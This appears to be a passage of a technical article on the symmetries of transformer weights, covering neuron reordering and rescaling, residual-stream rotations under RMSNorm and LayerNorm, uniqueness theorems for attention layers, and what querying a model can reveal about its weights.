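Tran and colleagues use these symmetries to match the experts of separately fine-tuned models. One method subtracts the average router vector from each r_i, which cancels any vector added to all of them, and compares the results. The other compares products of each expert's weight matrices that don't depend on the order of its neurons. In image models with four experts, both methods chose orders that ranked on average between second and fifth of the 24 possible orders. The second method has a weakness with ReLU experts, because rescaling their neurons changes these products without changing the function.

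### What this implies for studying single neurons

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the symmetries of ReLU justify the common practice in interpretability research of studying individual neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them. They prove that the matrices that pass through ReLU are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes to itself. Conversely, any finite set of directions that all these matrices preserve must consist of neuron axes, up to sign. The neuron axes are thus a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats them differently from other directions.

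One experiment tested the algebra on a small image classifier. It applied either a random reordering and rescaling or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The rotations reduced accuracy significantly more, as expected if later layers can undo reordering and rescaling but not rotation.

A second experiment bears more directly on interpretability. It counted the units in image models that matched a labelled visual concept, before and after rotating the activations. In a standard ResNet-50, which has a ReLU at the point measured, the count fell as the rotation grew. It didn't fall in a version without that ReLU, and it rose in a ConvNeXt model, which also has no activation function there. However, the models without the activation function started with far fewer matching units, so their counts had less room to fall.

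The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) takes the opposite view, though its author plans to reconsider it in light of these findings. The notebook argues that if a network has equivalent versions in which no single unit represents a given face, then finding a unit that does is just luck. This is a good argument for the value vectors inside an attention head, where any invertible matrix can mix the coordinates, but I don't think it works for MLP neurons, because the activation function rules out such mixing. GELU and SiLU allow even fewer changes than ReLU.

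However, a feature can still be spread over many neurons, and the symmetry argument does not show that training gives each neuron a single meaning. Godfrey and colleagues also tried to connect pairs of separately trained networks by only reordering and rescaling channels. Accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one layer, but an unrestricted linear map did better, so the neurons of one network were not simply those of the other in a different order.

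## The residual stream and its normalisation: when the whole model can be rotated

An MLP neuron has an axis of its own because an activation function acts on it separately. Nothing acts on the residual stream in this way. Every layer multiplies the stream by a matrix before doing anything nonlinear to it, and multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it back. In a model without normalisation, the stream can therefore use any coordinates at all. Take an invertible d by d matrix S and make two changes throughout the model:

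- Multiply everything that writes to the stream by S on the right. This covers W_E, any learned position table, every W_O and W_2, and the output biases of each layer.
- Multiply everything that reads from the stream by S⁻¹ on the left. This covers every W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_1, any gate or router weights, and W_U.

The stream now holds xS instead of x. A layer that reads it computes xS S⁻¹W = xW, so its queries, keys, values and neurons are unchanged. Its output z becomes zS, and the skip connection adds xS + zS = (x + z)S. Because S cancels before a head forms its queries, neither rotary encoding nor shared keys restrict the choice of S. At a width of 768, S has 589,824 free parameters.

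### Why RMSNorm requires a rotation

RMSNorm comes between the stream and the matrix that reads it. After the change of basis, the reading matrix receives n(xS), where n divides a vector by its root mean square. Multiplying by S⁻¹ then gives x divided by the root mean square of xS, which has the same direction as the original n(x) but can differ in length.

Suppose S doubles the first of two coordinates. The vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), so RMSNorm divides it by twice as much and the output is half as long as it should be. The output for (0, 1) is correct, while the output for (3, 4) is 69% of the correct length. Since the error depends on the vector, no adjustment to the weights corrects it for all inputs.

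S therefore has to stretch every vector by the same factor, which makes it a number times an orthogonal matrix Q. At a width of 768, Q has 294,528 free parameters, about half as many as S.

### Folding the gains

Most rotations don't pass through RMSNorm's gains. Take gains of 2 and 1, the stream vector (1, 1), and this rotation:

```
Q = |  0.6  0.8 |      Qᵀ = | 0.6  -0.8 |
    | -0.8  0.6 |           | 0.8   0.6 |
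```

The vector (1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so the normalisation layer only applies its gains and outputs (2, 1). The rotated vector, (−0.2, 1.4), also has a root mean square of 1. The gains turn it into (−0.4, 1.4), and rotating back gives (0.88, 1.16) instead of (2, 1).

We can fix this by moving the gains into the weight matrices before rotating. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains and W is a matrix that multiplies the normalisation layer's output, then (n(x)G)W = n(x)(GW). We can therefore set the gains to one, provided we replace every such W with GW. In the example, the rotated vector is now multiplied by QᵀGW, where Qᵀ restores (1, 1) and G turns it into (2, 1).

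Folding preserves the model's function, and we can reverse it or replace the old gains with any other nonzero ones. The gains are therefore redundant parameters. GPT-2 small has 19,200 of them, 768 in each of its 25 normalisation layers.

### SliceGPT's theorem, line by line

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that any orthogonal Q preserves a transformer with RMSNorm, a property they call computational invariance. For a model that normalises the input to each layer, the argument runs as follows:

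1. Fold every gain into the matrices that read from its normalisation layer.
2. Replace W_E with W_E Q. The stream starts at xQ instead of x.
3. The first normalisation layer receives xQ. Since Q keeps lengths, it divides by the same number as before and outputs n(x)Q.
4. Replace each input matrix W_in with QᵀW_in. The layer computes n(x)Q QᵀW_in = n(x)W_in, so everything inside it is unchanged, including the attention weights and the neurons. Input biases stay as they are.
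5. Replace each output matrix W_out with W_out Q, and each output bias b with bQ. The layer now adds zQ instead of z.
6. The skip connection gives xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q, so the next layer starts from the same situation as in step 3.
7. After the last layer, replace W_U with QᵀW_U. The output logits are the same as in the original model.

| Weights | After folding | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| W_E and any position table | unchanged | W_E Q |
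| W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_1 and any gate | GW | QᵀGW |
| W_O, W_2 and output biases | unchanged | W_O Q, W_2 Q, bQ |
| W_U | GW_U | QᵀGW_U |

Each normalisation layer has its own G, but Q is the same in every row and at every depth.

In *ARO*, a paper on training methods, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) tested the theorem on a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters. They used KL divergence to measure the largest change in any next-token distribution. One shared rotation caused essentially no change, but giving every matrix its own random rotation caused a significant one.

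*Privacy from Symmetry* uses the theorem to avoid sending a user's original token embeddings to a server. The user rotates the embeddings with a secret Q and sends the result to the server, which runs a copy of the model with matching weights. The server can still compute whatever Q preserves, including the vectors' lengths, the distances between them and the attention logits. The method replaces each layer's gains with a single learned number, which changes the model, and perplexity rose by 0.4% after fine-tuning. Folding the gains would have allowed the same rotations without changing the model.

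### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector x from each coordinate, which multiplies x by M = I − J/d, where J is the d by d matrix of ones. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (13, 11, 12) both become (1, −1, 0), which is then rescaled to (1.22, −1.22, 0). Adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the output, because LayerNorm removes the component of x along (1, 1, ..., 1).

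Two sets of free parameters follow from this, one in the matrices that write and one in those that read.

A layer can add any multiple of the all-ones vector to the residual stream without changing the predictions, because each later LayerNorm removes it before the stream is used. We can therefore add a constant to every entry in a row of W_O or W_2, and the constant can differ between rows. In GPT-2 small, these matrices have 46,080 rows in total.

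Once the gains are folded into the matrices that read the stream, each of these matrices receives a normalised vector whose entries sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every entry of a column then leaves the output unchanged, because the constant is multiplied by that zero sum. For example, the columns (5, 1, 4) and (15, 11, 14) both turn (1.22, −1.22, 0) into about 4.9. The query, key, value and W_1 matrices of GPT-2 small have 64,512 columns in total, and each column can be shifted by its own constant. If the gains are still in place, the amount added to each entry must be the constant divided by that coordinate's gain.

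Mean subtraction also limits which rotations are allowed. Take LayerNorm with gains of one, the vector (1, −1), and the Q above. LayerNorm leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The rotated vector is (1.4, 0.2), which LayerNorm turns into (1, −1), and rotating back gives (−0.2, −1.4) instead of (1, −1). So Gong and colleagues are wrong to list LayerNorm with unit gains as sufficient for exact invariance. In their test, switching from RMSNorm to LayerNorm caused only a very small change, but random weights make this an easy case. On average, only 1/d of a random vector's squared length lies along the all-ones direction, so mean subtraction removes little.

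There are two ways to get an exact result.

Ashkboos and colleagues convert the model to RMSNorm. The stream is a sum of everything written to it, so we can subtract the mean from each contribution instead of at each normalisation layer. W_E becomes W_E M, and every W_O, W_2, output bias and position vector is multiplied by M in the same way. The entries of the stream then always sum to zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute the same thing. LayerNorm's learned offset, if it has one, moves into the next layer's input bias. The program can now use RMSNorm, so any orthogonal Q is allowed.

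Alternatively, we can keep LayerNorm and choose a Q that leaves the all-ones vector unchanged, and so commutes with M. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) identifies these rotations and counts (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free parameters, or 293,761 for GPT-2 small. His derivation doesn't transform the learned gains, so they have to be folded first here too.

The rotation of the converted model has 767 more free parameters than that of the model that keeps LayerNorm. These parameters determine the one direction along which the converted model's residual stream always has no component. With LayerNorm in place, this must be the all-ones direction, because that is the direction LayerNorm removes.

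### One rotation for every layer

The skip connection adds the stream x to each layer's output z without first multiplying x by a matrix. If the stream is rotated to xQ₁ and the layer's output to zQ₂, with different rotations, the sum xQ₁ + zQ₂ is generally not a rotation of x + z. Q₁ and Q₂ must agree on every vector that the stream can carry, so they must be equal if those vectors span the whole space.

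To use a different rotation at each layer, the program has to multiply the skip connection by Q₁ᵀQ₂. No existing weight matrix can absorb this product. LLaMA-2 7B has a width of 4,096 and 64 skip connections, so the extra matrices would have about 1.07 billion entries, in a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Van Nierop points out that these matrices add exactly as many parameters as the extra choices of rotation make redundant.

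Ashkboos and colleagues accept the extra matrices on the skip connections because they want to make the model narrower. At each layer they choose the rotation that lines up the coordinate axes with the directions in which the stream varies most, and then delete the coordinates with the least variation. They had planned to use the same Q at every layer, but the main directions differed too much between layers. Deleting coordinates also shrinks the matrices on the skip connections.

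Only the deletion changes the model's predictions, not the rotation. Deleting a quarter of the coordinates raised LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity from 5.47 to 7.24 and OPT 66B's from 9.33 to 9.68. Without the rotation, deleting even a few of the smallest columns raised perplexity into the thousands.

Every rotation gives the same predictions until something is deleted, so one rotation is better than another only if the model predicts better after the deletion. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) chooses the rotation by how strongly each direction affects the output as well as by how much the stream varies along it. With 30% of the coordinates removed from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, perplexity was 57.17 with SliceGPT's rotations and 30.14 with this method's, compared with 11.76 for the full model.

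### Gains that cannot be folded

Folding works when a matrix comes directly after the gains. Some models, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, normalise a layer's output just before adding it to the stream. The layer then adds n(z)G, with no matrix between G and the addition. If we moved G into the matrices later applied to the stream, it would also multiply everything else in the stream.

Suppose we want to write such a model's stream in the coordinates given by Q, changing the output matrix to W_out B and the gains to G′. Assume that no gain is zero and that z can point in any direction.

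1. The layer has to add n(z)GQ, so we need n(zB)G′ = n(z)GQ for every z.
2. Multiplying by the inverse of G′ gives n(zB) = n(z)GQG′⁻¹. Both n(zB) and n(z) always have a root mean square of 1, so GQG′⁻¹ keeps all lengths and is orthogonal.
3. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose must give the identity, which means QᵀG²Q = G′². Separate gains on normalised queries and keys led to the same kind of condition, so if the entries of G² are all different, Q can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

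Here the restriction applies to the whole model, since every layer shares Q. Coordinates with gains of equal size can still rotate among themselves.

The original 2017 transformer normalises the stream itself after each addition, as does the algorithm in the SliceGPT paper. The proof works for this form as long as the normalisation has no gains. With gains, the skip connection carries the multiplied vector, so the gains can't be folded into the next layer's weights. The language models that Ashkboos and colleagues compress normalise only the copy that each layer reads.

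### Tied embeddings

When a model reuses the embedding matrix as the unembedding, W_U = W_Eᵀ. A rotation Q preserves this tie, because the rotated unembedding QᵀW_Eᵀ is the transpose of the rotated embedding W_E Q. Folding the last normalisation layer's gains G into the unembedding breaks the tie, because the unembedding becomes GW_Eᵀ while the embedding is still W_E.

If we untie the embedding and unembedding matrices, we can apply any rotation, but the model has to store both matrices. For GPT-2 small, this adds 38.6 million parameters to the original 124 million.

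If the embedding and unembedding must stay tied, the last gains can't be folded into the unembedding. With G′ as the new gain matrix, the output logits stay the same if n(x)QG′QᵀW_Eᵀ = n(x)GW_Eᵀ, and when W_E has rank d this requires QG′Qᵀ = G. If the gains are all different, Q can again only reorder coordinates and flip signs, so the final normalisation layer alone rules out every continuous rotation, even though all the other gains can be folded.

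Without normalisation, a model with untied embeddings allows any invertible change of basis S. Tying the embeddings sets W_U = W_Eᵀ. The change of basis then turns W_E into W_E S and W_U into S⁻¹W_Eᵀ, which are transposes of each other when S is orthogonal, so tying reduces the allowed changes to orthogonal ones.

### The small constant in the norm

If RMSNorm were exactly n(x), we could also double everything that writes to the stream and leave the reading matrices unchanged, since the normalisation would remove the factor of two. But implementations add a constant ε to the mean square, and ε doesn't grow with the stream, so the factor doesn't cancel exactly.

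How much this matters depends on the size of the stream's entries. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a mean square of 1, doubling the stream lengthens the normalised vector by about four parts in a million. If the entries are around 0.01, as they can be just after a small embedding, the vector grows by 3.6%, which is easily enough to change predictions. Multiplying ε by four would cancel the error exactly, but ε is a setting in the program rather than a weight.

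Rotations are unaffected, because they leave the mean square as it was.

### Removing the query matrix

A change of basis can also turn a weight matrix into the identity, which makes it unnecessary. *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2026) does this with the queries. The query matrices of all heads in one layer, placed side by side, form a matrix W_Q, which is usually d by d. For generic weights W_Q is invertible, so in a model without normalisation we can choose S = W_Q for that layer. The query matrix becomes W_Q⁻¹W_Q = I, the key matrix becomes W_Q⁻¹W_K, and each head takes its own slice of the stream as its query.

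This is exact, and it works for any one layer of a model with ordinary skip connections and untied embeddings. If the embeddings are tied, they have to be untied unless W_Q happens to be orthogonal. A second layer would need a different S, and the skip connections allow only one. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that all the query matrices can go at once in two special cases, again without normalisation:

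- The model has skip connections around attention but none around the MLPs. Each MLP's output matrix can then write in the coordinates that the next layer needs.
- All layers share the same weights, so a single S suits every layer.

Counting parameters shows why ordinary models aren't covered. A model of GPT-2 small's size has 7,077,888 query parameters in its 12 layers. S has 589,824 free parameters, and the changes to queries and keys inside the heads have another 589,824 in total. Together these are far too few to turn every W_Q into the identity.

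Karbevski and Mijoski give an exact condition for when a ReLU MLP without a skip connection can replace one with a skip connection. Some set of neurons must have input and output weights whose products sum to minus the identity. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, flipping the signs of those neurons' input weights then adds exactly the input x to the MLP's output, as the skip connection would have done. For generic weights, no such set exists.

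Normalisation is the larger obstacle. With RMSNorm, S has to be orthogonal, so we usually can't turn even one layer's query matrix into the identity. Without rotary encoding, we can first change basis inside each head so that the columns of its folded query matrix are perpendicular and have length one. A rotation can then turn the full query matrix into the identity only if the columns of different heads are also perpendicular, and no change of basis inside the heads can make them so. For LayerNorm, Karbevski and Mijoski find that passing a general change of basis through the normalisation would require an MLP to compute a function that standard MLPs can't represent exactly.

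They also trained GPT-style models from scratch with the query matrix fixed at the identity in all 12 layers. None of the theorems applies to these models, because the models had LayerNorm, tied embeddings, all the usual skip connections and different weights in each layer.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 124 million | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller MLPs | 117 million | 2.955 |
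| Standard, narrower stream | 118 million | 2.956 |
| No query matrices | 117 million | 2.944 |
| No query matrices, larger MLPs | 124 million | 2.929 |

The equal loss of the first and fourth models suggests that training can find an equally good model without query matrices, at least at this size. The two models could still give different next-token predictions.

The comparison also somewhat favours the reduced models. Their attention logits were halved to suit the missing matrix, and their peak learning rates, chosen by search, were about three to four times the usual GPT-2 and GPT-3 rate, which the standard models used. Karbevski and Mijoski didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, and the differences in the table are at most 0.027. Giving the standard models the same learning-rate search and repeating each run several times would show how much of the match is due to the tuning.

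## Are there other equivalent weights? What the uniqueness theorems prove

Each change described so far preserves a model's predictions because of an algebraic identity. But two equivalent models might still differ in a way that none of these changes explains. Ruling that out requires assuming that two models behave the same and proving how their weights must be related. Such proofs exist for a single attention layer, some feedforward networks and the last step of a whole model.

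*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of changes complete, or maximal, if for any two functionally equivalent settings outside an exceptional set of weights, the group contains a change that turns one into the other. The exceptional set can contain only solutions of polynomial equations, so it has measure zero. The paper's example is the function abx, with parameters a and b. If two settings give the same nonzero function, multiplying a by some number c and dividing b by c turns one into the other. The settings (0, 5) and (3, 0) both give the zero function, but no c connects them. The group is still maximal, because all such exceptions satisfy ab = 0.

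### Why different heads cannot cancel

In 2024, Tran and colleagues proved that the known changes are complete for an attention layer without rotary encoding. If two such layers agree on every sequence of real vectors, of every length, then reordering the heads and choosing one A and one B per head turns one layer into the other. The theorem assumes that:

- no head is wider than the residual stream;
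- every query-key product and value-output product has the full rank that its factors allow;
- within each layer, no two heads have the same query-key product.

The proof relies on heads being linearly independent as functions. If the outputs of several heads with different query-key products sum to zero on every input, then each head's value-output product is zero.

A method from the 2026 paper on positional encodings by Tran and colleagues gives a short proof for two heads. Let q be the vector at the query position and x_j the vector at position j. Let C₁ and C₂ be the heads' query-key products, which we assume are nonzero, and M₁ and M₂ their value-output products. We omit the divisor √d_h.

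1. Each head's output is a fraction whose denominator is the softmax total. Multiplying the sum of the two outputs by both denominators gives

   Σ_j Σ_k exp(q C₁ x_jᵀ + q C₂ x_kᵀ) (x_j M₁ + x_k M₂) = 0.

2. Exponentials of different polynomials can't cancel, even with polynomials multiplying them, unless the exponents differ only by a constant. So the terms that share an exponent must add up to zero by themselves.
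3. Take j = 2 and k = 3, with the query elsewhere. The only other term whose exponent involves the same vectors has j = 3 and k = 2, and the two exponents are equal only if C₁ = C₂. Since C₁ and C₂ differ, the term stands alone, and x₂ M₁ + x₃ M₂ = 0 for all x₂ and x₃. Both M₁ and M₂ must be zero.

With more heads, the sum in step 1 runs over one position per head, and the rest of the argument is the same.

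Subtracting one layer from another that computes the same function gives a single layer that contains the heads of both and always outputs zero. Each head in the first layer must share its query-key product with a head in the second, because otherwise its value-output product would be zero, which the rank assumption rules out. The heads therefore pair up, with the same query-key and value-output products within each pair, and the layers have the same number of heads. Two full-rank factorisations of the same matrix differ by an invertible matrix between the factors. This matrix is A for the query-key product and B for the value-output product.

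The rank assumption is necessary. If one column of W_Q is zero, the matching column of W_K can take any values, and usually no A turns one choice into another.

The theorem describes attention without a causal mask, but it also covers decoder-only layers. In a causal layer, the last position attends to every token, so the mask doesn't change its output. Without positional encoding, moving any token to the end doesn't change its unmasked output. Two causal layers that agree on every input therefore also agree without the mask.

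### The rotary theorem

A rotary head has a separate matrix C(t) = W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ for each distance t. Tran and colleagues prove that two rotary layers compute the same function only if they differ by reordering heads, rotating and scaling the planes of the queries and keys, and changing the basis of the values. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank, that no C(t) is zero, and that any two heads in a layer have different C(t) for at least one t.

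For generic weights, no two heads share a matrix at any distance, so the three steps above work unchanged. The full theorem also covers heads that share some of their matrices. For example, stretching one query coordinate and shrinking the matching key coordinate gives a different head with the same C(0). Two terms in step 3 can then have the same exponent, so the step proves only that certain sums of value-output products are zero. Tran and colleagues use combinatorics to separate these sums. Their tools include Hall's marriage theorem, which determines when one can pick a different element from each of several sets.

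Step 2 generalises the fact that eˣ is not a ratio of two polynomials. If some exponentials did cancel, we could divide the equation by one of its terms to turn that term into 1. Differentiating with respect to the input's entries would then remove the 1 and leave a shorter equation of the same kind. Repeating the division and differentiation would eventually make the exponential of a nonconstant polynomial equal to a ratio of polynomials, which is impossible.

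Once the heads are paired, their matrices agree at every nonzero distance. Each plane contributes its own sine and cosine, so Q_u K_uᵀ and Q_u J K_uᵀ must each be the same for both heads in every plane. Because the first product is the same, an invertible 2 × 2 matrix relates the two heads' factors. Because the second is also the same, this matrix must commute with the quarter turn J, so it can only rotate and scale the plane. Agreement at distance zero alone would not be enough, because a token's logit for itself depends only on the symmetric part of C(0).

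This argument still holds with a causal mask because it uses only finitely many distances, and a late enough position can attend to earlier tokens at all of them.

### Feedforward networks

*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* traces the question back to Hecht-Nielsen, who raised it for feedforward networks in 1990. In 1993, Fefferman and Markel showed that the function of a tanh network determines its architecture and its weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping their signs. Kůrková and Kainen, among others, extended such results to broader classes of networks.

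With one hidden layer, the reason is again that different units can't cancel. Suppose that several tanh neurons with a single input x, no two of them equal up to sign, add up to a constant. If x can be complex, each neuron becomes infinite at some points, because tanh z is infinite at z = iπ/2. These points are closer to the real line for neurons with larger input weights. The neuron with the largest input weight therefore becomes infinite at a point where all the others are finite, so its output weight must be zero for the sum to stay constant. The same argument then applies to the neuron with the next largest input weight, and so on.

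SiLU also becomes infinite at certain complex inputs, and the ones closest to zero are ±iπ. The argument therefore shows that the weights of a SiLU layer are unique up to reordering and joint sign flips. For generic weights, only reordering is possible. GELU is finite for every complex input, so it needs a different proof.

For ReLU networks, Tran and colleagues call it an open question whether reordering and positive rescaling form a maximal group in general. They credit Phuong and Lampert (2020) and Grigsby and colleagues (2023) with proofs for restricted widths. Under their definition of maximal, however, the group is not maximal for networks with two or more hidden layers. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only ReLU outputs, which are never negative. If its input weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs zero, and the weights that produce such neurons form a set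 of positive measure.

### Two conflicting claims about whole models

Wang and Wang present the symmetry group of a full transformer as the product of its layers' groups. Each layer's group contains the reorderings of heads and the changes of basis within each head. They apply this result to GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen, under conditions that generic weights should meet. In June 2026, Tran and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no existing work had fully characterised the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

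The product formula is wrong for a model's full set of weights because it omits swapping two MLP neurons and rotating the residual stream, which both preserve every prediction. The table counts the continuous changes for LLaMA-2 7B, which has untied embeddings.

| Change | Free parameters | In the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns and scales of queries and keys | 131,072 | yes |
| Bases of the value vectors | 16,777,216 | yes |
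| One rotation of the residual stream | 8,386,560 | no |
| Scales of the SwiGLU neurons | 352,256 | no |
| Normalisation gains | 266,240 | no |

The product omits about a third of these 25.9 million parameters, as well as every reordering of neurons. Wang and Wang report over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. Twelve layers of twelve heads, each with two invertible 64 × 64 matrices, give 1,179,648 dimensions, so Wang and Wang appear to have counted only the changes inside heads.

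Even if the formula is meant to describe only changes to the attention weights, with all other weights fixed, it fails for GPT-2. LayerNorm lets us add the same number to every entry in a row of W_O without changing any prediction. GPT-2 small has 9,216 such rows, and no change of basis inside a head has this effect when W_V has full rank. The claim holds only for single attention layers, where it agrees with the theorems above. The experiments on GPT-2 can't show that the formula covers every change, because they test only the changes someone thought to try. For example, swapping two neurons would also have passed, but the formula leaves it out.

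In their 2024 paper, Tran and colleagues look for changes that are sufficient to keep a whole transformer block's output the same, but they don't claim to have found all of them. Their block has no skip connections, so the coordinates between its attention layer and its MLP can be in any order, independently of other blocks. This isn't possible in an ordinary transformer.

Combining the single-layer theorems doesn't give a theorem for the whole model. Each compares the outputs of two layers, but equivalent models need only the same final output, so their individual layers could compute different things. For example, without normalisation, two neighbouring layers can be swapped if neither reads anything the other writes. This can't happen with generic weights, but a complete theorem would have to rule out every possible rearrangement. Henry and colleagues did this for deep networks of unnormalised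 attention, which have no softmax.

### Vectors that never reach a layer

The attention theorems assume that two layers agree on every sequence of real vectors, but layers in a language model receive far fewer sequences. Without position vectors, the first layer receives only normalised rows of W_E, one for each token in the vocabulary. Later layers receive only the vectors that some text produces, and with a fixed context length there are finitely many texts. The theorems don't apply if two layers agree on all of these inputs but disagree on others, which can happen.

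For example, LayerNorm lets us add constants to the columns of W_Q without changing any query in the model, although the theorem for all real vectors would rule out these changes.

A small vocabulary can have a similar effect. Suppose the first layer has no normalisation and some vector v has a dot product of 1 with every embedding. Then adding vᵀa to W_K, for any row vector a of length d_h, adds a to every key, just as a key bias would. Without rotary encoding, this shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the softmax output doesn't change. Such a v exists whenever the embeddings are linearly independent, as they usually are in toy models with fewer tokens than dimensions. For generic embeddings of 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, no such v exists.

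A ReLU neuron may fire on some real-valued vectors but never on one that a text produces. Changing its output weights then also leaves every prediction the same.

A finite vocabulary doesn't always add freedom, however. Take a first layer without normalisation or positional encoding, and fix the last token of the text. A head's output then depends only on how many times each token b occurs. If n_b is that number and w_b is the exponential of the token's attention logit, the output is

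Σ_b n_b w_b e_b M / Σ_b n_b w_b.

The counts n_b can now replace the real variables in the proof. Fractions whose denominators aren't multiples of one another can cancel only if each fraction is constant, which would make e_b M the same for every token. If the differences between embeddings span the stream, M must be zero. So for generic weights the heads are still independent, and the uniqueness theorem still holds. To compare two layers of 12 heads, we multiply by the 24 denominators and get a polynomial of degree 24 in the counts. If this polynomial is zero for every text of up to 25 tokens, it is zero everywhere.

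This argument doesn't carry over to later layers, because their input vectors depend on one another and on the weights of earlier layers. The original proof doesn't carry over either, because it differentiates with respect to the entries of the input, which we can't do on a finite set. Later layers may still have little extra freedom. GPT-2 can receive about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different texts of 1,024 tokens, and requiring equal predictions on all of them imposes far more equations than the model has weights. But counting equations doesn't prove that the known changes are the only ones.

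### What equal predictions determine

One uniqueness result requires no assumptions about a model's interior. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give the same next-token probabilities, their final hidden vectors differ by an invertible linear map, provided that these vectors and the unembedding are diverse enough.

Let z(x) be the row vector of width d that a model computes from text x and multiplies by W_U, and let u_k be the column of W_U for token k. Primes mark the same quantities in a second model of the same width.

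1. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of tokens k and 1 is z(x)(u_k − u_1). Collect the differences u_k − u_1 in a matrix U. Equal probabilities then mean that z(x)U = z′(x)U′ for every text x.
2. Suppose U′ has rank d. Then some matrix R satisfies U′R = I, and multiplying by it gives z′(x) = z(x)A, with A = UR.
3. Suppose also that the vectors z′(x) span all d dimensions. Then A must be invertible, and the vectors z(x) span all d dimensions too.
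4. Substituting back gives z(x)U = z(x)AU′, so U = AU′. Each column of the second unembedding is therefore u′_k = A⁻¹u_k + c, with the same vector c for every token.

Adding the fixed vector c to every column of W_U does not change the softmax. If the models also have biases on their output logits, these can compensate for a constant shift t in the hidden vectors, so the map becomes affine, z′(x) = z(x)A + t.

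At a width of 768, the diversity condition requires only 768 texts with linearly independent final vectors and 769 tokens with suitable unembeddings. The proof therefore works for real language models with finite vocabularies, regardless of how each model computes its final vector.

If both models end with RMSNorm, the matrix A that maps one model's final vectors to the other's must be orthogonal. If we fold the gains into W_U and ignore the small constant ε, every final vector has length √d. Then z(x) and z(x)A have the same length, so z(x)(AAᵀ − I)z(x)ᵀ = 0 for every text x. This equation is linear in the entries of the symmetric matrix AAᵀ − I, which has 295,296 independent entries at a width of 768. That many sufficiently varied texts are enough to force AAᵀ = I.

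In practice, rounding makes A harder to determine in some directions than in others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small's final vectors appeared to span only 757 of their 768 dimensions. At higher precision they spanned all 768, but varied very little in about a dozen directions.

Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose logits nearly agree. If the squared distance between the two models' logit vectors averages at most δ², a linear map matches their final vectors with an average squared error of at most δ²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's unembedding matrix. This is consistent with the examples of Nielsen and colleagues, in which models with nearly equal probabilities have unrelated hidden vectors, because the logits in those examples can be far apart.

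None of this determines the vectors in earlier layers. As future work, Lee and Kondor suggest extending the proof to these vectors by working out what the later layers require of their inputs.

### What queries can recover

Model extraction, the attempt to recover a model's weights by querying it, runs into the same limits. Earlier attacks recovered some ReLU networks almost exactly, in some cases by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output changed. Carlini and colleagues point out that making such tiny changes is impractical for language models, because these models accept only tokens.

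Their own attack starts from the last layer. The logit vectors for more than d different texts all lie in a d-dimensional space, which reveals the model's width, d. Factoring the table of logits then gives the unembedding multiplied by an unknown d by d matrix. They applied this to OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

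Querying a model can also show whether it uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. With LayerNorm, subtracting the average logit vector from each logit vector cancels the learned offset, and the resulting vectors span one dimension fewer than the originals. With RMSNorm, the number of dimensions stays the same.

Carlini and colleagues prove that no number of queries can recover a transformer's unembedding matrix exactly. They change the basis of a model's residual stream, in a way its normalisation allows, to build a second model with a different unembedding matrix but identical outputs.

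Tied embeddings usually rule out most of these changes. An attacker who knows the embeddings are tied still can't recover the embedding matrix exactly, because reordering the residual stream's coordinates still leaves every prediction the same.

Queries cannot detect any function-preserving change, because equivalent models answer every query identically. For LLaMA-2 7B, the changes in the table leave at least 25.9 million free parameters that no query can determine, or about 0.4% of the model's 6.7 billion. Whether queries could in principle determine all the rest depends on a uniqueness theorem for whole models, which has not been proved.

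## Carrying out and checking a full translation

We can combine these changes into one procedure that rewrites every matrix of a trained model without changing its predictions. The version below is for a Llama-type model, which has RMSNorm before each layer, rotary encoding, grouped-query attention, SwiGLU neurons, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and no biases.

### The procedure

First convert the weights to 64-bit numbers. Run the original model on a few test texts, at least one of them thousands of tokens long, and save its intermediate values as well as its output logits. Then make the changes in this order:

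1. Fold the gains. For each normalisation layer with gain matrix G, replace every matrix W that reads from it with GW and set the gains to one. The stream, queries, keys, values and neurons must all stay the same.
2. Rotate the residual stream. Draw one orthogonal matrix Q for the whole model. Replace W_E with W_E Q, every reading matrix W (including W_U) with QᵀW, and every W_O and W_2 with W_O Q and W_2 Q. The stream changes from x to xQ, but its length must stay the same, and so must the queries, keys, values and neurons.
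3. Change the queries and keys. For each key head, draw an angle and a scale for every rotary plane and build A from them. Replace W_K with W_K A⁻ᵀ, and replace W_Q with W_Q A in every query head of the group. The attention logits must stay the same at every distance.
4. Change the values and outputs. For each value head, draw an invertible B. Replace W_V with W_V B, and replace W_O with B⁻¹W_O in every query head of the group. What each head adds to the stream must stay the same.
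5. Rescale the neurons. Multiply each ungated input vector u_j by a nonzero number c_j and divide the output weights v_j by it. The gates must stay the same, and so must the vector that each neuron writes.
6. Reorder the neurons, moving g_j, u_j and v_j together. The MLP's output must stay the same.
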